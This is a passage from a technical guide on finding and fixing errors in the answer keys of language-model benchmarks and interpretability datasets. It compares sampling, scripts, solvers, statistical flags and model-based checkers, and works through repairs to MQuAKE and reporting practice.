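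| Independent source | Finding a second list and reading the disagreements | False labels, missing answers | Errors in both sources |
| Solver | Hours of programming | False labels, missing answers, questions with no answer | Errors in the encoding, and anything outside puzzles and formal problems |
| Statistical flags | Minutes of computing, given enough model outputs | Mostly false labels, some scoring faults | Missing answers, items on which all models do the same |
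| Disagreement with strong models | A few dollars or more, plus reading the flagged items | False labels, missing answers, undetermined inputs, scoring faults | Errors that the models share with the key, off-target pairs |

### Reading a random sample

Having judges relabel a random sample is the only one of these checks that gives an error rate for the whole list. The judges should answer each item before they see its label. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had two experts relabel 222 disputed items without seeing the original label or a model's answer. The experts agreed on 76% of the items at first and 93% after discussion, so a second judge is worth adding. Crowd workers without special training agreed much less, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

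Judges also need to know the language well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, asked a native speaker to review questions from Thai exams. In one, the scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, which removed the correct option. Someone working from an English translation would have been unlikely to figure out what had happened.

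How long this takes depends on how carefully the judges work. In a 2021 check of image labels, crowd workers spent 5 seconds per image and experts spent 67. At the experts' speed, one judge would need just under two hours for 100 pairs.

A sample can miss a rare fault. If 5 of 500 pairs have the same fault, a sample of 100 contains none of them about a third of the time. Contradictions between two entries are even harder to find, because such a sample includes both entries only 4% of the time.

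### Scripted tests

A script can compare every entry with every other in seconds. For a list of word pairs, it should look for:

- inputs that appear more than once with different labels
- pairs whose input and output are identical
- different labels that begin with the same token
- gold labels that the scoring script rejects.

The experimenter can find labels that the scoring script rejects by submitting each gold label to the script as if a model had given it. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a revision of a benchmark with 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, describes six items that this check would have caught. One label was "21%", but the script tried to read it as a whole number and crashed, so no answer could earn the point. The benchmark also contained the same question twice, once with the label "46%" and once with "Not answerable".

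Scripts can also catch mistakes by human reviewers. Zhang reviewed all 208 items labelled "Not answerable" to decide whether "none" should also count as correct. One item asked for two more companies, but the document contained only one that fitted. After two rounds of reading, the item was still classed as one where nothing fitted, and an automatic test then found the company.

But *Australia → Sydney* would pass every test on the list above. A script finds a wrong label only if the label breaks a rule that someone wrote down. It can also flag correct labels, as the program that searched MQuAKE for conflicts probably did.

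### Independent sources and solvers

Comparing a key with a second list works well for capitals, where two good sources rarely disagree. It works less well for translations, because two good dictionaries often list different synonyms, and somebody has to read all the differences. The sources must also be independent, since two lists of verb forms scraped from Wiktionary will share Wiktionary's mistakes.

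For puzzles and formal problems, a solver can work out the answer from the question. A search of all positions would have shown that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Solvers can also list every solution, which reveals incomplete keys.

A solver's answer depends on how someone translated the question into formal terms. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*) reviewed two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. FOLIO also asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. The labels a solver derived from FOLIO's formulas differed from the key 18% of the time, but the human reviewers changed only 17 of the 202 labels, or 8%. Most of the differences came from errors in the formulas.

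A calculation that tests an item directly can be a very reliable check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an audit of mathematical statements that people or models had translated into a formal language. In one dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 translations that had been labeled "correct", and expert review found real defects in all 41. In another dataset, 8 of 12 flagged translations were defective. A language model that checked the meaning had missed many of these defects. Most tasks in a typical suite, such as translating *bench* into French, can't be checked by calculation.

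### Confident learning

Statistical methods look for labels that don't fit a model's predictions. A well-known example is confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied to ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and let it predict the rest, until every item has predictions from a model that wasn't trained on it.
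2. Use the predictions to estimate how often items of one class carry the label of another, such as tigers with the label "cheetah".
3. Add up these estimates to get the probable number of errors, $m$.
4. For each item, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. Flag the $m$ items with the lowest results.

Crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, averaged across the test sets. For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images, or 6%.

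Experts then checked a sample of the ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged, and found errors in 16% of them. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so the estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%. Confident learning had therefore found less than a third of the errors.

It missed some kinds of error much more often than others. The table shows the experts' judgements.

| Experts' judgement | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
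|---|---|---|
| The alternative label is right and the recorded one wrong | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Flagged images were over five times as likely as unflagged ones to have a label that the experts would replace, but only 1.4 times as likely to have a second correct label. The method is therefore much better at finding false labels than incomplete ones, but incomplete keys are the more common problem in translation and antonym tasks.

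Confident learning also needs many examples of each class, but in a list of translations nearly every label appears only once. More recent methods use the probabilities of a language model that has already learned the words.

### Flags from answer probabilities

Song and Park used such probabilities to look for flawed multiple-choice questions. They replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and then compared the probabilities that three small open models gave to the letters A to D. If models still chose a city, they treated the question as a candidate for human review.

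Across 4,000 questions from four benchmarks, this test produced 30 candidates. The test itself caused 21 of them. In 15 of those, the question contained a negation, as in "Which of these is not a mammal?", so a city was also a correct answer. The other 9 candidates had possible flaws, including three wrong labels.

To see how many flaws the method missed, Song and Park used 373 questions that experts had rechecked for another study. The experts had found 9 flawed questions. The city test flagged 2 of these (22%) and nothing else. When Song and Park added the judgements of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the two methods together flagged 11 questions, including 4 of the 9 flawed ones (44%). With only 9 flawed questions, these percentages are very uncertain, and 4 of 9 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%.

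The city test can also miss the most serious errors. Suppose the key lists 9 for an arithmetic question whose correct answer is 6. When the other options are Paris, Lima and Oslo, a capable model will choose 9 because it is the only number, and the wrong label will pass the test.

### Flags from response patterns

Truong and colleagues instead looked at which models get which items right. They assume that a single ability explains the scores, so that a model with ability $\theta_i$ answers an item of difficulty $z_j$ correctly with probability

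$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}.$$

Under this assumption, models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given item right. An item that strong models miss and weak models get right is suspicious. This could happen if the key lists only *cacti* and the stronger models tend to answer *cactuses*.

Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by how badly they fitted this pattern, and experts read the 50 worst in each. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those items had real flaws. In GSM8K, the experts found 16 flawed questions that the earlier recheck by MIT researchers had missed. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because Truong and colleagues also counted scoring faults, such as a script that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

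The method cannot detect a wrong label, such as *Australia → Sydney*, if all models score the same on that item, because the correlation is then undefined. This happens when every model misses the item or every model gives the wrong answer in the key. Experimenters should therefore also read the items that every model misses, which takes little time.

A low correlation doesn't show what caused it either. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes a similar measure and presents it as a first filter that can't distinguish a wrong key from an ambiguous question or an item that tests a different skill. In a suite that mixes translation with capitals, a good item might look suspicious just because the two tasks test different skills.

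The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information. Public leaderboards have that many results for well-known benchmarks, but nobody has them for a new list of 60 verbs.

### Reading the items that strong models get "wrong"

An experimenter with only one or two strong models can read every item on which a model disagrees with the key, as the MIT researchers did. This works only if the model is good, because a model that gets half of 500 items wrong by itself would leave 250 to read.

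Zhang used this approach for MMLongBench-Doc-V2, starting from questions where one document-reading system gave a confident answer that didn't match the key. The revision changed 106 of the 1,082 items. The recorded answer was wrong in 26 and incomplete in 16, and another 38 questions needed rewording. Most of the rest either had a missing document or were labelled "Not answerable" when they did have an answer.

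Zhang points out that the benchmark's overall error rate "remains unmeasured" because nobody checked a random sample, so the rate could differ from 10%. A capable system also disagreed with the key on about 95 questions where Zhang could not prove the key wrong.

Other researchers have used models to narrow down what people need to read. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) searched for errors in datasets of factual claims by selecting items on which at least one model disagreed with the human label and three model-based judges approved of the model's reasoning. The researchers then read 344 items and found 117 wrong labels, about one in three.

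A flag is more likely to be right when the models are more confident. Nahum and colleagues combined the predictions of four models, each run with four prompts. When the combined prediction was more than 95% confident in a different label, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

### How reliable are models as checkers?

Someone has to read the items a checker accepts to measure what it misses. Brunello and colleagues did this and found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 items from FOLIO and 42 of 100 items from MALLS, whose formulas GPT-4 had written. They then asked three models to judge each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

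The best of the three, Gemma 4 31B, rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. It accepted around half of all the items, and more than 97% of those were correct. About four of the accepted formulas were wrong, so the model caught nearly all of the 117 wrong ones. Telling the models to be suspicious gave worse results than neutral prompts.

This is far better than the 22–44% in Song and Park's study, but the task was easier. The prompt contained both the sentence and the formula, so the model could compare them without outside knowledge, whereas to check a translation or a capital it has to rely on what it learned in training. In addition, 29 of the wrong formulas had plain syntax errors.

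The model also proposed corrections. With these in place, a reviewer who made no mistakes would need to read 20% of the FOLIO items to bring the dataset to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% without help. But when the team ran the same procedure on a dataset that was already correct, the models' changes introduced errors into up to 5% of it, so someone needs to read such corrections before accepting them.

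When an answer key has few errors, most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if it rarely flags a correct pair. Suppose a checker finds every error and wrongly flags 3% of the correct pairs. In a list of 500 pairs with 60 errors, it flags about 73, and 82% of those flags are right. If the list has 5 errors, it flags about 20 pairs, and about a quarter of those flags are right.

More elaborate checkers can open files and run programs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect the questions, labels and scoring scripts of 168 benchmarks. On three benchmarks with lists of known faults, the agent found between 62.5% and 83.3% of the listed faults. People reviewed 56 of the serious faults it reported in other benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%. The agent may do worse at finding faults that nobody has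 noticed yet.

Running the models costs little. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five models costs less than $15, or under 30 cents a task, and a word pair should cost much less. Most of the expense is the time people spend reviewing the flags.

A model can find scoring faults only if its input shows how the script marked real answers. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the key and several models' responses for each of 100 GSM8K problems. About 30 of the problems had faults, and around 28 of those faults were in the scoring. Of the faults o1 reported, 98% were real.

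### Errors that the checker and the key share

A model that checks an answer key can't flag a wrong label if it would have given the same answer. This is most likely when the checker learned from the same source as the model that wrote the key, as when ChatGPT writes a list of capitals and a later OpenAI model checks it. If the checker saw the test set during training, it may have memorised the wrong labels.

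Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. It works equally well for a key and a checker. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the key contains a certain kind of error, $p_2$ the probability that the checker makes the same error, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The share of items on which both are wrong is

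$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose a key is wrong on 10% of the items and a checker would make the same kinds of errors on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of the items, so the checker misses one in twenty of the key's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers, both are wrong on 2.1% of the items, and the checker misses about one in five. In the worst case, all the checker's errors fall on items the key also gets wrong, and it misses half.

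Using a checker from a different company seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related.

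Better models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make may be harder to detect by comparing models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

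Checking for contradictions can find some shared errors without any labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake. In the written answers that Gorbett and colleagues examined, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, as a model would if it firmly believed that Australia's capital was Sydney and not Canberra.

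Shared errors can also distort the corrected scores. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their combination of models agreed with it. The corrections raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first place. GPT-4 was one of the models used to choose which labels to review, so many of the errors it shared with the key probably remained and still earned it points. Much of the improvement is surely real, but the corrected score is probably somewhat too high.

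### A worked audit of 500 pairs

The best way to find shared errors is to have people read some of the items that no model flagged. Suppose a fluent judge reads a random sample of 100 pairs from a list of 500 and finds 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 7–20%, or 35 to 100 errors in the full list. Because the sample covers a fifth of the list, a standard correction narrows the interval slightly, to 7–19%.

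Separately, models flag 120 of the 500 pairs, and the judge finds that 40 of these are wrong. At least 8% of the list is therefore wrong, but the flags alone don't show how many errors the models missed.

The random sample can answer that. If 8 of its 12 errors were among the flagged pairs, flagging finds about two thirds of all errors. The total is then about

$$40 \div \frac{8}{12} = 60,$$

which matches 12% of 500. With only 12 sampled errors, however, the true share that flagging finds could be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

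Combining the two checks gives a more precise estimate. The judge has read all 120 flagged pairs, so the 40 errors found there are certain, and only the errors among the 380 unflagged pairs need to be estimated. If the sample included 76 unflagged pairs, as expected, the 4 errors found among them suggest a rate of 5%, or 20 errors among all 380, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 49. Adding the 40 known errors gives a total of 48 to 89, or 10–18% of the list.

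The judge has now read 196 different pairs, since 24 of the flagged pairs were also in the sample. At 67 seconds each, that takes a little over three and a half hours. Reading the other 304 would take nearly six more hours and would probably find about 16 more errors.

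## Repairing an answer key and reporting its error rate

Someone who has found 60 wrong labels in a list of 500 can delete those items, replace their labels, accept more answers or change the questions. Each repair can introduce a new bias. MQuAKE is a good example because three groups have repaired it in different ways, mainly to deal with the 998 items whose labels conflict with other items' edits when all 3,000 items are edited.

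### Deleting the faulty items

Wang, Chen and colleagues deleted the 998 items and kept the other 2,002. This repair is simple, and the remaining set works with every editing method. But the deleted third had more steps and fewer edits per question, on average, than the rest. Deleting it lowered the average number of steps from 3.0 to 2.7 and raised the average number of edits from 2.0 to 2.2, so the deleted items averaged about 3.6 steps and 1.6 edits.

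This pattern occurs because an item's label becomes wrong if another item edits a step that the first item leaves unedited. A long chain with one edit has several unedited steps, but a chain with an edit at every step has none, so it always survives.

The effect is even clearer in a larger set. Zhong, Lu and colleagues started with the 9,171 items in their cleaned version of the full dataset and extracted 6,334 that don't conflict with one another. The table shows the share of each type they kept, calculated from their counts.

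| Steps in the question | One edit | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 100% | – | – |
| Three | 9% | 56% | 100% | – |
| Four | 0% | 3% | 28% | 100% |

Questions with an edit at every step make up 58% of the smaller set and 40% of the full one. To answer them, a method only has to find the right new facts in the right order. A real update would more often change one fact in a chain and leave the rest as the model learned them, and the smaller set has only 77 such questions with three or four steps.

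Deleting items can also favour one method over another. With GPT-3.5 and edits in batches of 100 items, DeepEdit led MeLLo by 17 points on the original 3,000 items and by 29 points on the 2,002 that remained. The scores imply that MeLLo did better on the deleted items, matching the key on about 27% of them, compared with about 21% for DeepEdit.

Wrong labels explain part of this, because a method that applies the edits correctly loses the most points to them. But in a batch of 100, only about 14% of the items have a conflict, which would be about 420 of the 998 removed items. Even if DeepEdit got no points for those, it matched the key on only 37% of the other removed items, compared with 60% of the items that stayed. DeepEdit is particularly good at handling many edits, and on a separate set of questions with four steps and four edits, it scored 51% while MeLLo scored 4%. Removing items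 with few edits therefore probably helped DeepEdit, which was developed by the same group that removed them.

The revised version by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, who made the original dataset, still has 3,000 items, but it also shifts toward questions with more edits. Among four-step questions, the number with a single edit fell from 224 to 51, while the number with four edits rose from 268 to 313. Anyone who deletes items can check for such shifts by comparing the deleted items with the rest, and can report scores separately for each type of question.

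### Hiding conflicting edits

Zhong, Lu and colleagues wanted to keep the whole dataset, so they wrote a program that prepares a separate collection of edits for each question:

1. List the steps in the question's chain of facts, and note which of them the item itself edits.
2. Find any edits from other items that would change the remaining steps.
3. Hide those edits and leave all the others available.
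4. Ask the question, then restore the hidden edits before moving on to the next one.

Let $E$ be the set of all edits and $C_i$ the edits that conflict with item $i$. Restricting the method to $E \setminus C_i$ makes the recorded answer correct again. A four-step question loses at most four edits, and editing 1,000 items of the full set produces 1,171 distinct edits, so finding the right edit remains about as hard as before.

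This works for methods such as MeLLo and GWalk, which store edits outside the model. It doesn't work for methods that change the model's weights, because the experimenter can't switch off one edit for a single question and would have to edit a fresh copy of the model for every item. Zhong, Lu and colleagues made the 6,334-item set for these weight-changing methods, but two of them, MEND and ROME, still did badly on it. With Vicuna-7B and edits from all the items, MEND scored 7% and ROME less than 1%, while GWalk scored 57%, and conflicting labels can't explain the two low scores.

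Hiding edits also means that each question has its own version of the facts. Helsinki's official language is Black Speech for one question and Finnish for another. A system in real use has a single memory, and its answers should be consistent. An experimenter could test for consistency by recomputing every label from all the edits at once. But the labels would then change with every new selection of edits, and some of the new chains would need facts that the dataset doesn't contain.

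### Rewriting the questions

The same team had Llama 3.1 rewrite all the questions, including those with no missing information, to keep the style consistent. They prompted the model with a chain of relations and asked for three questions that expressed all of them. They then repeated their synonym check, inspected the few questions that failed, and corrected some by hand.

Rewriting every question also changes the ones that had no errors, and the new wording may favour some methods. Questions that spell out every relation may particularly suit GWalk, which starts by breaking a question into relations.

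The gains from different repairs aren't additive, either. With all 3,000 items edited, resolving the conflicts raised GWalk's score by 32 points. The new questions alone raised it by 5.5 points, but all the repairs together raised it by only 32. It is unclear why the new questions added so little to the combined gain, so the separate gains are a poor guide to how much each fault lowered the score.

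### Letting a stronger model choose the label

A stronger model can replace wrong labels quickly, and most of its answers will be good. But if a question has several good answers, the key will record only the one the model gave.

Suppose every word in a list has two equally good translations, and the model that writes the key chooses the more formal one 80% of the time. If a test model has the same habit but chooses independently for each word, it matches the key on 68% of the words ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A model with no preference matches 50%, and one that prefers the informal word 80% of the time matches 32%. All three models translate every word correctly. A test model from the same family as the one that wrote the key may match more than 68%, because it may also make the same choice for the same word.

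It is safer to have the stronger model suggest answers and let a fluent judge add all the acceptable ones to the key.

### Accepting several answers

If the model writes out its answer, a script can check whether it is on the list of acceptable answers. Studies of a model's internals often track the probability of one token instead, and this measure has to change when several answers are acceptable.

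Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, added up the probabilities. They used activation patching to study how Llama 2 translates words, and took the accepted translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and knowledge base. Earlier work had used translations from GPT-4. For the French word for a shop, their list includes *commerce*, *magasin* and *boutique*. If $T$ is the set of tokens that begin an accepted word, the measure is

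$$P(T) = \sum_{t \in T} p(t).$$

Suppose a model gives *magasin* a probability of 0.35, *boutique* 0.25 and *commerce* 0.20, for a total of 0.80. An intervention then moves 0.15 from *magasin* to *boutique*. The total is still 0.80, but if the key lists only *magasin*, the measured probability falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and the intervention seems to have damaged the translation.

A token that begins two accepted words counts only once. When Dumas and colleagues compared two concepts or two languages, they also made sure that the sets had no tokens in common. The same approach works for comparisons with a foil. If $F$ is the set of tokens that begin the wrong answers, the measure becomes

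$$\Delta = \log \sum_{t \in T} p(t) - \log \sum_{f \in F} p(f).$$

With one token in each set, this equals the difference in logits that Lu and colleagues used.

First tokens can still give credit to the wrong word. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, give the example of *organ* and *organizer*, which may start with the same token. A stricter measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a word and then adds up the accepted words:

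$$P(A) = \sum_{w \in A} \prod_{k} p(w_k \mid w_{<k}).$$

Here $A$ is the list of accepted words and $w_k$ is the $k$-th token of word $w$. Both studies put words in quotation marks, so the closing mark can serve as the last token. Without it, a model that was about to write *organizer* would also get credit for *organ*. The stricter measure takes more computation, because the model has to process each accepted word.

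Longer lists of accepted answers give a model more ways to score by accident. Experimenters can estimate this effect by adding up the probabilities of the listed tokens on prompts about unrelated words. A wrongly accepted answer is also hard to notice later, because the script marks it as correct.

Zhang therefore counted "none" as correct for a question labelled "Not answerable" only if the part of the document the question mentions exists and what the question asks about is verifiably absent from it. "None" is a fair answer to a question about bicycles in a photograph that shows no bicycle, but not to a question about pages that don't exist. Of the 208 labels, 14 met this standard.

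### Words with two meanings

Körner and colleagues accepted only one translation per word and required the whole word to match. They wanted a precise analysis that also covered languages with fewer resources. Human translators provided the expected answers, and native speakers then sorted the model's outputs into categories such as synonyms, wrong grammatical forms and broader terms.

A list of synonyms can't solve the problem of a source word with two unrelated meanings. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", but the answer key listed *attorney*. EuroLLM, the model being studied, could answer *avocado* in an ordinary run. When the researchers patched in an average taken from other language pairs, the answer changed to *attorney*. The patch seemed to improve the translation, but both answers were correct. Adding *lawyer* to the key wouldn't have changed the result, because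 *avocado* would still have counted as wrong.

The same effect could have contributed to one of Dumas and colleagues' main findings, that averaging a concept over several languages makes the right translation more probable. Their list also covers only one concept per item, so averaging may have helped the model choose the expected meaning rather than translate better.

The judges need to know the language well to sort out such cases. Körner and colleagues also say that *pécheur* can mean either "sinner" or "fisherman". But the French for "fisherman" is *pêcheur*, with a different accent, so *fisherman* was a real mistake.

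An experimenter can specify the meaning by writing *avocat (fruit)* or adding a sentence. But the model then has to use the hint, which is a different task from translating a word on its own. The example pairs would need hints too, and a task vector from such prompts might represent "translate the meaning in brackets". If the choice of meaning doesn't matter to the study, it is simpler to accept both translations or leave the word out.

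Rewording a question can also introduce new ambiguities. Zhang revised a question about a company's total debt because it was unclear whether leases counted. The new version asked for "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but this could include $41 million of borrowings that appeared only in a note. The final version names the lines on the balance sheet.

### One dataset name, several versions

Recent studies use different versions of MQuAKE. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses the 2,002-item version because of the conflicts in the original. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses both the original and the 2,002-item version. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses 200 items from the original authors'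 revised version, and its result for four-step questions is based on 60 of them.

Other studies select their own test items. *ACE* (2025) keeps only items on which the model reasons correctly before any edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses 240 two-step questions with an edit in the first step and 359 with an edit in the second.

These choices may all be reasonable, but they make scores hard to compare. Descriptions of the test sets can also be confusing. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tests on the 3,000-item set and says it shares no items with the full dataset. The 3,000-item set is a subset of the full dataset, so this can be true only if someone first removed the shared items from the full dataset.

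Even naming the dataset version may not be enough to reproduce published results. Zhong, Lu and colleagues updated their dataset after running their experiments and warn that the new files may give slightly different results from those in the paper.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge an answer key if the paper gives:

- the source and version of each list, with a copy of the final pairs
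- the rule for selecting items, and how many it removed
- who checked the labels, how many they checked, and how they chose them
- the estimated error rate with its interval, with false labels and missing answers counted separately
- the main result recomputed on the checked items.

The main statement for the audit of 500 pairs described earlier could be: "One fluent judge read 196 pairs, including a random sample of 100. We estimate that 60 of the 500 labels are wrong (95% interval 48–89)."

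The experimenter should recompute the result on the random sample, because pairs that models flagged are more likely to be wrong or difficult, and should score the same items with both the old key and the corrected one. If a task vector keeps 85% of the normal accuracy under the old key and 93% under the corrected one, about half of the apparent loss came from the key. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, so this result needs an interval too.

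Zhang's revision is a good model for publishing corrections. It includes the original file and a record of all 106 changes, so anyone who disagrees with a correction can reverse it. Each entry gives the old label, the new one and, in all but 13 cases, the page or calculation that supports the change. Those 13 are marked as missing a reason.

### Proposals for interpretability research

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who study mechanisms to state whether they are making a causal claim, how the experiment supports it, and which assumptions it needs. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

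These requirements don't include a check of the labels, but they leave an obvious place to report one. One assumption Lin and Liu list for activation patching is that the measure of behaviour reflects the property under study. A key that marks good answers wrong can violate it.

Few authors seem to follow such a standard yet. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so these results don't give a rate for the whole field. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the main text.

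Software can enforce some checks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that grades a dataset green, yellow or red before searching for a circuit. Among other things, the library checks for duplicates, single-token answers, and whether the model gets enough items right. None of the checks the paper lists tests whether a label is true, but a user might take a green result as approval of the answers.

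### How much checking a small study needs

A full audit may not be worthwhile for exploratory work. The first test of an idea may fail for reasons unrelated to the key, and the time might be better spent on another model or a larger sample. A few bad labels also do not hide a large effect. Fluent judges are not always available. Körner and colleagues had native speakers label all the English and Chinese outputs they analysed, but had the resources to cover only 111 concepts in Russian.

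For many studies, reading the word pairs takes a small part of the time needed to run the experiments and write the paper. At 10 to 67 seconds per pair, 300 pairs take between 50 minutes and about five and a half hours. The burden is more serious for a suite of 40 tasks, where reading 100 pairs from each would take between 11 and 74 hours.

A sensible compromise is to read short lists in full, sample the longer lists behind the main claim, and say which lists nobody has checked. A claim that depends on a difference of a few points needs more checking than one about a large effect. Other researchers are likely to reuse the lists, so publishing the corrected pairs saves them from repeating the work.
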